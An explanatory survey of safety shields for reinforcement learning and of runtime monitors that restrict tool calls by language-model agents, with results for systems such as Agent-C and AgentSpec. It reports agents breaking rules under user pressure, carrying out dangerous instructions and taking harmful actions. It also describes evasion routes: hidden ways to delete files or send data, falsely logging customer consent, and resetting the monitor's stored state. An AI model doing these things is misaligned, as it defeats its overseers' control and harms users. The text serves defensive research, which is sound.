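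The paper's main contribution is Tempestpy, a software library that connects an existing program for computing shields to the standard interface for reinforcement-learning environments. A user supplies a model and a safety rule, and the library computes the risk of every action in every state once before training. During training, it hides actions whose risk is too high. Previously, users had to read the program's output table into their own code.

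Pranger and Könighofer think reinforcement-learning researchers have seldom used shields mainly because they lacked such tools. Another reason is the work of building a model. Their library generates the model automatically for a set of grid worlds designed for the library. For any other environment, the user has to write both the model and a function that translates each of the agent's observations into a state of the model.

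### Continuous movement and a rule against loops

A robot that can turn by any angle and drive any distance has infinitely many actions, so a shield can't list them. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use formulas instead. Their robot has to reach a target in an unfamiliar area using a laser scanner that measures the distance to obstacles in several directions. One formula forbids turning right when a reading shows an obstacle too close for the turn. Others limit how far the robot may drive. These rules depend only on the current readings, so the shield needs no memory to apply them.

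With the collision rule alone, a robot with a poor policy could move back and forth in front of an obstacle until time ran out. The researchers therefore added a rule against repeating an action in the same position within a set number of steps. Because this rule depends on history, the shield keeps a queue of recent positions and actions, rounded to a grid so that it can detect near-repetitions.

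The robot had already finished training when they added the shield. They also tested a "blind" version of it, which no longer received the scanner's readings, although the shield still did. Each result is an average over five sets of 100 runs:

| Shield | Trained robot: reached target | Trained robot: collided | Blind robot: reached target | Blind robot: collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 3% | 22% | 78% |
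| Collision rule | 87% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Collision and loop rules | 90% | 0% | 47% | 1% |
| Both rules, with the closest safe turn | 92% | 0% | 69% | 1% |

In the last row, the shield replaced an unsafe action with the safe one whose turn was closest to the turn the robot had chosen. The remaining collisions happened because the scanner measures in only a limited number of directions, and more sensors would prevent them.

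The loop rule can leave the robot with no allowed action. With a queue of 100 entries and the coarsest grid for actions, this happened in 336 of 500 test episodes. With the finest grid it never happened, but a formal check showed that it still could. Kim and colleagues run this *realizability* check before the robot starts, and use only settings for which the shield will always have a safe action. The check can be too strict because it also considers situations the robot could never reach.

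A robot still learning behind this shield would have to observe the queue. Each entry holds five numbers, so even a queue of 13 entries would add 65 numbers to the 30 the robot already observes.

The check also assumes that the robot's movements are predictable. It proves that a safe action always exists, but it doesn't limit how long the shield may take to find one. Kim and colleagues list this as an open problem.

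### The cost of a large model

The table $T$ needs no history, but someone has to build a model, and the table needs an entry for every winning state in it. Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a single shield for a line of three cars, and after 12 hours the computation was less than 3% complete. When they reduced the largest permitted gap from 200 metres to 50, it finished in 78 minutes. Tempestpy also works only for small models, because it stores every state separately.

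One remedy is *abstraction*, which leaves out whatever doesn't affect safety. In the experiment with the simulated car, the agent received the car's exact position and heading, but the shield only needed to track which sides had a wall within 60 pixels. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the best current methods can handle environments with billions of states, though real applications may need far more.

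The smaller model must still include everything the real environment can do. Abstraction usually restricts the agent more, because the shield has to treat all states that look the same in the model as if each were the most dangerous of them. The function that translates observations into the model's states also has to be correct, or the shield will look up the wrong entry.

Another remedy is *decomposition*, which gave each car in the line its own small shield. Separate shields for the three cars with the 50-metre limit took 3 seconds to compute instead of 78 minutes. For ten cars and the full 200 metres, the computation took 6.5 seconds, because every car can use a copy of the same table. These shields are still completely safe, and the cars don't need to communicate. But a joint shield may allow combinations of actions that separate shields must block. The designers must also find suitable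 guarantees that the agents can rely on from one another, such as not hitting the car in front. Brorholt and colleagues found these guarantees by hand and describe doing so as an art.

The promises also made learning easier. Since no car had to guard against being hit from behind, the researchers could train the cars one at a time, starting at the front. Each run's score was the sum of the distances between the cars over 100 seconds, so lower was better. Cars that chose randomly among safe actions had an average score of 71,871. A single policy for all the cars did only slightly better, even with more training, while training them one at a time brought the score down to 26,435.

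They also trained unshielded cars with MAPPO, a leading algorithm for training several agents, and penalised them for unsafe states. The best of these policies got its cost down to 16,854 by driving so close that it risked a crash. The penalties often raised the cost of the others above 100,000. In a second test, a chemical plant with ten storage units, the shielded agents trained one at a time had the lowest cost, 172, compared with 291 for MAPPO and 292 for a single shielded policy.

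A shield can also avoid the large table by *looking ahead* from the current state while the agent is running, but it can miss dangers beyond its horizon. Suppose the car near the cliff is at distance 9 and speed 3, and the shield looks only two steps ahead. If the driver stays at speed 3 and slides, the car ends up at distance 5. Braking on ice then takes it to distance 2, still on the road, so the shield allows the driver to stay at speed 3. But from distance 5 and speed 3, the driver can no longer guarantee staying on the road, and a third step can take the car over the edge.

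A shield that looks $k$ steps ahead can recognise a state as lost only if the state's rank is at most $k$. The highest rank in the car example is 2, so looking at the next action and two further steps would be enough. In a larger environment, the highest rank may be in the thousands, and designers may not know it without doing the whole computation. Brorholt and colleagues criticise an earlier method for several agents for the same reason. Its shields, which merge when agents come close to one another, look only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they don't guarantee safety forever.

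*Model-predictive shielding* recovers the guarantee by using a backup policy, such as braking to a stop, and a set of states from which that policy is known to be safe. The shield simulates the agent's next action and allows it if the resulting state is in this set. Otherwise it uses the backup policy. The method does not need a table of the whole environment, but it assumes that the environment is deterministic, so that one simulation is enough to predict the result. It also blocks actions that would be safe only with a better backup policy.

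When an exact model isn't available, a shield can look ahead using an approximate one. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall, 2024) extends this approach to continuous states and actions. The guarantee then holds only with a certain probability. Goodall also adds safety penalties directly to the agent's policy update, which made learning more stable in his experiments.

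## How much history must a monitor keep for agents that use software tools?

A language model becomes an agent when developers let it call software tools, for example to read files, query a database or send email. The model writes each call as text, and a surrounding program runs it and returns the result. A monitor inside that program can refuse a call, just as a shield blocks an action.

Suppose an office agent has to follow two rules. The first is "never delete the production database". A monitor can check this from the current call alone, because the rule applies whatever the agent did before. The second is "send nothing outside after reading a confidential file". The same email may be fine before the agent reads such a file and forbidden afterwards, so the monitor has to store one bit recording whether the agent has read one.

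### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Computer security had monitors of this kind long before language models. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when its next step would break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties. A monitor sees a single run, so whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. The program might end at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a violation that later steps might correct. And the monitor has to act at some definite step, so every violation must be detectable after finitely many steps.

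Once a customer has paid, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering the goods. It can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop acting. The monitor can't enforce every safety property either. If nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a printer, stopping the program doesn't prevent a longer wait, because time keeps passing.

Schneider describes rules with *security automata*, which work like the safety automaton for the water tank's valve. One of his examples, which is close to our second rule, forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. Its automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and the second has no transition for sending.

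A monitor for this rule only has to check whether the present call would break it, without looking ahead. An agent that makes no more calls sends nothing, so it can obey the rule forever from any state in which it hasn't yet broken it. The backward computation therefore adds no lost states, whereas the car near the cliff could be lost before it crashed because it kept moving. Separate monitors can enforce separate rules for the same reason. The two corridor rules conflicted because the robot had to go somewhere, but a monitor can always refuse an agent's call.

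A monitor must look ahead when harm can happen without another call. Suppose a shared folder copies its contents to an outside partner every midnight. If the agent moves a confidential file into the folder and then does nothing, the file still gets out, and the monitor has no call to refuse at midnight. Unless the agent is guaranteed to be able to remove the file in time, the monitor has to block the move.

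### Remembering events without their order

A monitor's memory can range from one bit to a complete log. Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, studied monitors that remember only the set of events that have occurred, which he calls a *shallow history*. With $n$ kinds of event, there are at most $2^n$ such sets, however long the program runs.

This is enough for several well-known security rules. Under the *Chinese Wall* policy, a consultant who has seen one bank's files may not open those of a competing bank. The monitor needs to know which files the consultant has opened, but not when. Another rule classifies programs by what they do. A program that has opened a network connection counts as a browser and may no longer read the user's files. One that has read the user's files counts as an editor and may no longer use the network.

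Some rules do depend on order. Fong's example is a rule that allows four events only in the order *a, b, c, d* or *b, a, d, c*. After *a* and *b*, the next event must be *c* if *a* came first and *d* if *b* did. A shallow history can't enforce this rule because it records only the set of past events, which is the same in both cases.

A monitor that stores only the set of past events can enforce more rules if it may also delete events from the set. Suppose an agent may not end its session while a file is open. The histories "open, close" and "open, close, open" produce the same set, but only the first allows the agent to finish. If closing the file deletes the record of opening it, the set contains that record only while the file is open. Fong proves that deletion makes more rules enforceable, but not every safety rule. If every event carries a time stamp, the set also records the order of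 events and so holds the same information as a full log.

He arranges these classes of rules by the information they require. The *memoryless* policies are at the bottom, and a monitor with a single state can enforce them. Our rule about the production database is memoryless.

### Labels as memory

*Information-flow control* attaches labels to data and restricts where labelled data may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) applies it to language-model agents in a system called FIDES. In its basic form, the agent's planner has a state $(h,\ell)$, where $h$ is the conversation so far and $\ell$ is its label. When a message $m$ with label $\ell_m$ arrives, the new state is

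$$(h \cdot m,\;\; \ell \sqcup \ell_m).$$

Here $h \cdot m$ is the conversation with $m$ added. The *join* $\ell \sqcup \ell_m$ is the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both $\ell$ and $\ell_m$.

With only two labels, "public" and "confidential", the join is confidential if either label is. The conversation's label starts as public and becomes permanently confidential when the agent reads a confidential file. This is the two-state automaton for our second rule. Pairing each state of the environment with the current label gives the same kind of product as in the water tank example, so we can check a rule about the past by looking only at the current pair. The monitor therefore has to remember only the label, even though the language model may need the conversation $h$ to do its work.

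Labels can also record trust. Fong covers one such policy, which Biba proposed in the 1970s. It lowers a program's trust level to that of the least trusted thing the program has read, then stops the program from changing anything more trusted. For a language-model agent, this guards against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads.

A label can also be a set of permitted readers. If Ann and Ben may read one document and Ben and Cara may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. With ten people there are 1,024 possible labels, so the automaton has up to 1,024 states.

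A single label for the whole conversation can block harmless calls. After reading a salary file, the agent could no longer send a public timetable to anyone outside. Labelling each piece of data separately would allow the agent to send it, but this takes more memory and works only if the data stay separate. A language model's output may depend on anything in its input, so FIDES by default gives the output the join of all the input labels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) observes that the conversation's label can then quickly become too restrictive.

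One remedy is to keep untrusted data away from the model that plans. FIDES and another system, CaMeL, both do this by using two language models. FIDES can store a tool's result in a labelled variable, which the planner can pass on without reading it. Siddiqui and others proposed another remedy: find the messages that influenced an answer and generate the answer again from those messages alone. The new answer may have a less restrictive label.

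No monitor can exactly enforce the rule "nothing sent outside may depend on the confidential file". As Schneider explains, whether information flows depends on what would have happened in other runs, for example if the file had contained something else. A monitor that watches one run has to enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on sending anything labeled confidential.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes FlowSeal, a system that keeps a set of identifiers for the records an agent has encountered. Whenever the agent calls a tool that writes or shares data, a checker receives the whole set and returns "safe" or "blocked". It gives no reason, since a reason might reveal something about a protected record. Because the checker has the identifiers of the records the agent has seen, it can detect a paraphrase or coded reference that a filter on the outgoing text might miss. The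 set is a shallow history in Fong's sense.

FIDES and FlowSeal check each call when the agent makes it. They let an agent read a confidential file even if it still has an email to send. This is safe because the agent can leave the email unsent, but then it may be unable to finish its task.

### Rules for single calls

Other systems let developers write their own rules. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, before a bank transfer, the monitor checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. The checks use only the current state and the planned action, so AgentSpec keeps no history beyond what the state contains, and it doesn't look ahead.

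The researchers gave 750 risky instructions in 25 categories to an agent that writes and runs code. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs (79%). The rules flagged nothing in two categories, where the agent's code didn't contain the flaw that the instruction asked for. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 91%. The researchers wrote the rules from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks, so the rules may catch less elsewhere. Rules that a language model wrote from a tenth of the cases caught 87% of the risky code in the rest.

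In a second test, a simulated household robot received dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without the rules, it carried out up to 79% of them, depending on the type of hazard, and with the rules it carried out none. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%. The checks took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while the agents ran for about 10 to 25 seconds.

*ShieldAgent* (2025) keeps more. It checks each action against a group of related rules, using a cache of the recent interaction to decide which of the rules' conditions are true. It also stores the steps of earlier successful checks as examples for new ones. These examples make the monitor more efficient, but they don't record what the current agent has done.

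### Rules about the order of calls

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C to enforce rules such as "identify the customer before opening an order". Agent-C keeps the full trace $\tau$ of tool calls, including their inputs, results and relevant facts about the tools' state. It allows a new call $c$ if some continuation $\rho$ makes the whole sequence $\tau c\rho$ satisfy the rules. A program called an SMT solver searches for such a continuation. If there is none, Agent-C makes the language model generate a different call.

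A monitor can enforce many of these rules without keeping the full trace. To enforce "identify the customer first", for example, it needs to store only the set of customers the agent has identified so far.

Agent-C looks ahead, but it checks only that some continuation obeys the rules, which is a weaker test than checking membership of the winning region. Suppose an agent that unlocks an account must later lock it again, and may lock it only after a supervisor approves. Agent-C would let the agent unlock the account at once, because there is a continuation in which the supervisor approves. But the supervisor may refuse, and then the agent can't obey the rules. A shield based on the winning region would make the agent get approval before unlocking the account. Agent-C also can't force the agent to make a call that the rules still require. If the agent ends its session too early, Agent-C records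 an error, and the proof that a finished session obeys all the rules doesn't cover that session.

The researchers tested Agent-C on simulated customer service tasks, 115 for a shop and 50 for an airline. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the rules. DynaGuard is a second language model that checks the agent's behaviour against a written policy.

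| Monitor | Shop: followed rules | Shop: completed task | Airline: followed rules | Airline: completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

Kamath and colleagues report that AgentSpec could not ensure that the agent identified the customer first. We would expect this if the current state doesn't show whom the agent has identified. But Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and AgentSpec's developers might have written better ones. Tasks also took longer with Agent-C, averaging 480 seconds compared with 333 without a monitor.

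More capable models break fewer rules, except when users try to get them to break one. Without a monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model in 2025, followed the shop's rules in 93% of ordinary tasks. In 17 tasks where the user wanted something forbidden, it followed the rules only 24% of the time and took the harmful action 29% of the time. With Agent-C as the monitor, it followed the rules every time.

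### Why the full guarantee is rarely available

The table $T$ requires a list of everything that each action could do in each state. Nobody has such a list for a call like "run this program". An AgentSpec rule against deleting files can search the program's text for a known delete command, but a program can delete a file in other ways. The rules that a language model wrote for AgentSpec were similarly incomplete, covering the sensitive system files in the examples but not others in the same folder.

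Our second rule has the same problem, because the monitor has to recognise every way of sending data, and Schneider warned that some may be hidden deep inside a system. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) shows that language-model agents have many. It presents NeuroTaint, which traces data from sources such as web searches to places where the data could do harm. Its catalogue of such places covers more than a dozen agent frameworks and includes running code, writing files, uploading to cloud storage and posting to outside websites. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a similar tool, Agent-Sentry, checks whether untrusted sources influenced the inputs of sensitive calls.

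A developer can instead refuse every call that isn't known to be harmless. As with other pessimistic models, this is safer but leaves the agent less freedom. One of the language model's rules for the household robot banned pouring altogether, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant.

The monitor also sees only part of the state. Agent-C can query a tool's database, for example to find out who owns an order, but its proof assumes that no other program changes the data. If another program changes the order just after the check, the monitor's decision is based on outdated data. Some relevant events, such as a customer agreeing to a change, aren't tool calls. To record this agreement in the trace, the researchers added a tool that does nothing else. If the model calls this tool when the customer hasn't agreed, the trace is wrong and the monitor will allow the change.

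Finally, the agent must not be able to alter the monitor's memory. If our office agent can run commands on the computer that stores the bit for "has read a confidential file", it may be able to reset the bit and then send the file. Schneider therefore requires that the monitored program be unable to write to the automaton's state.
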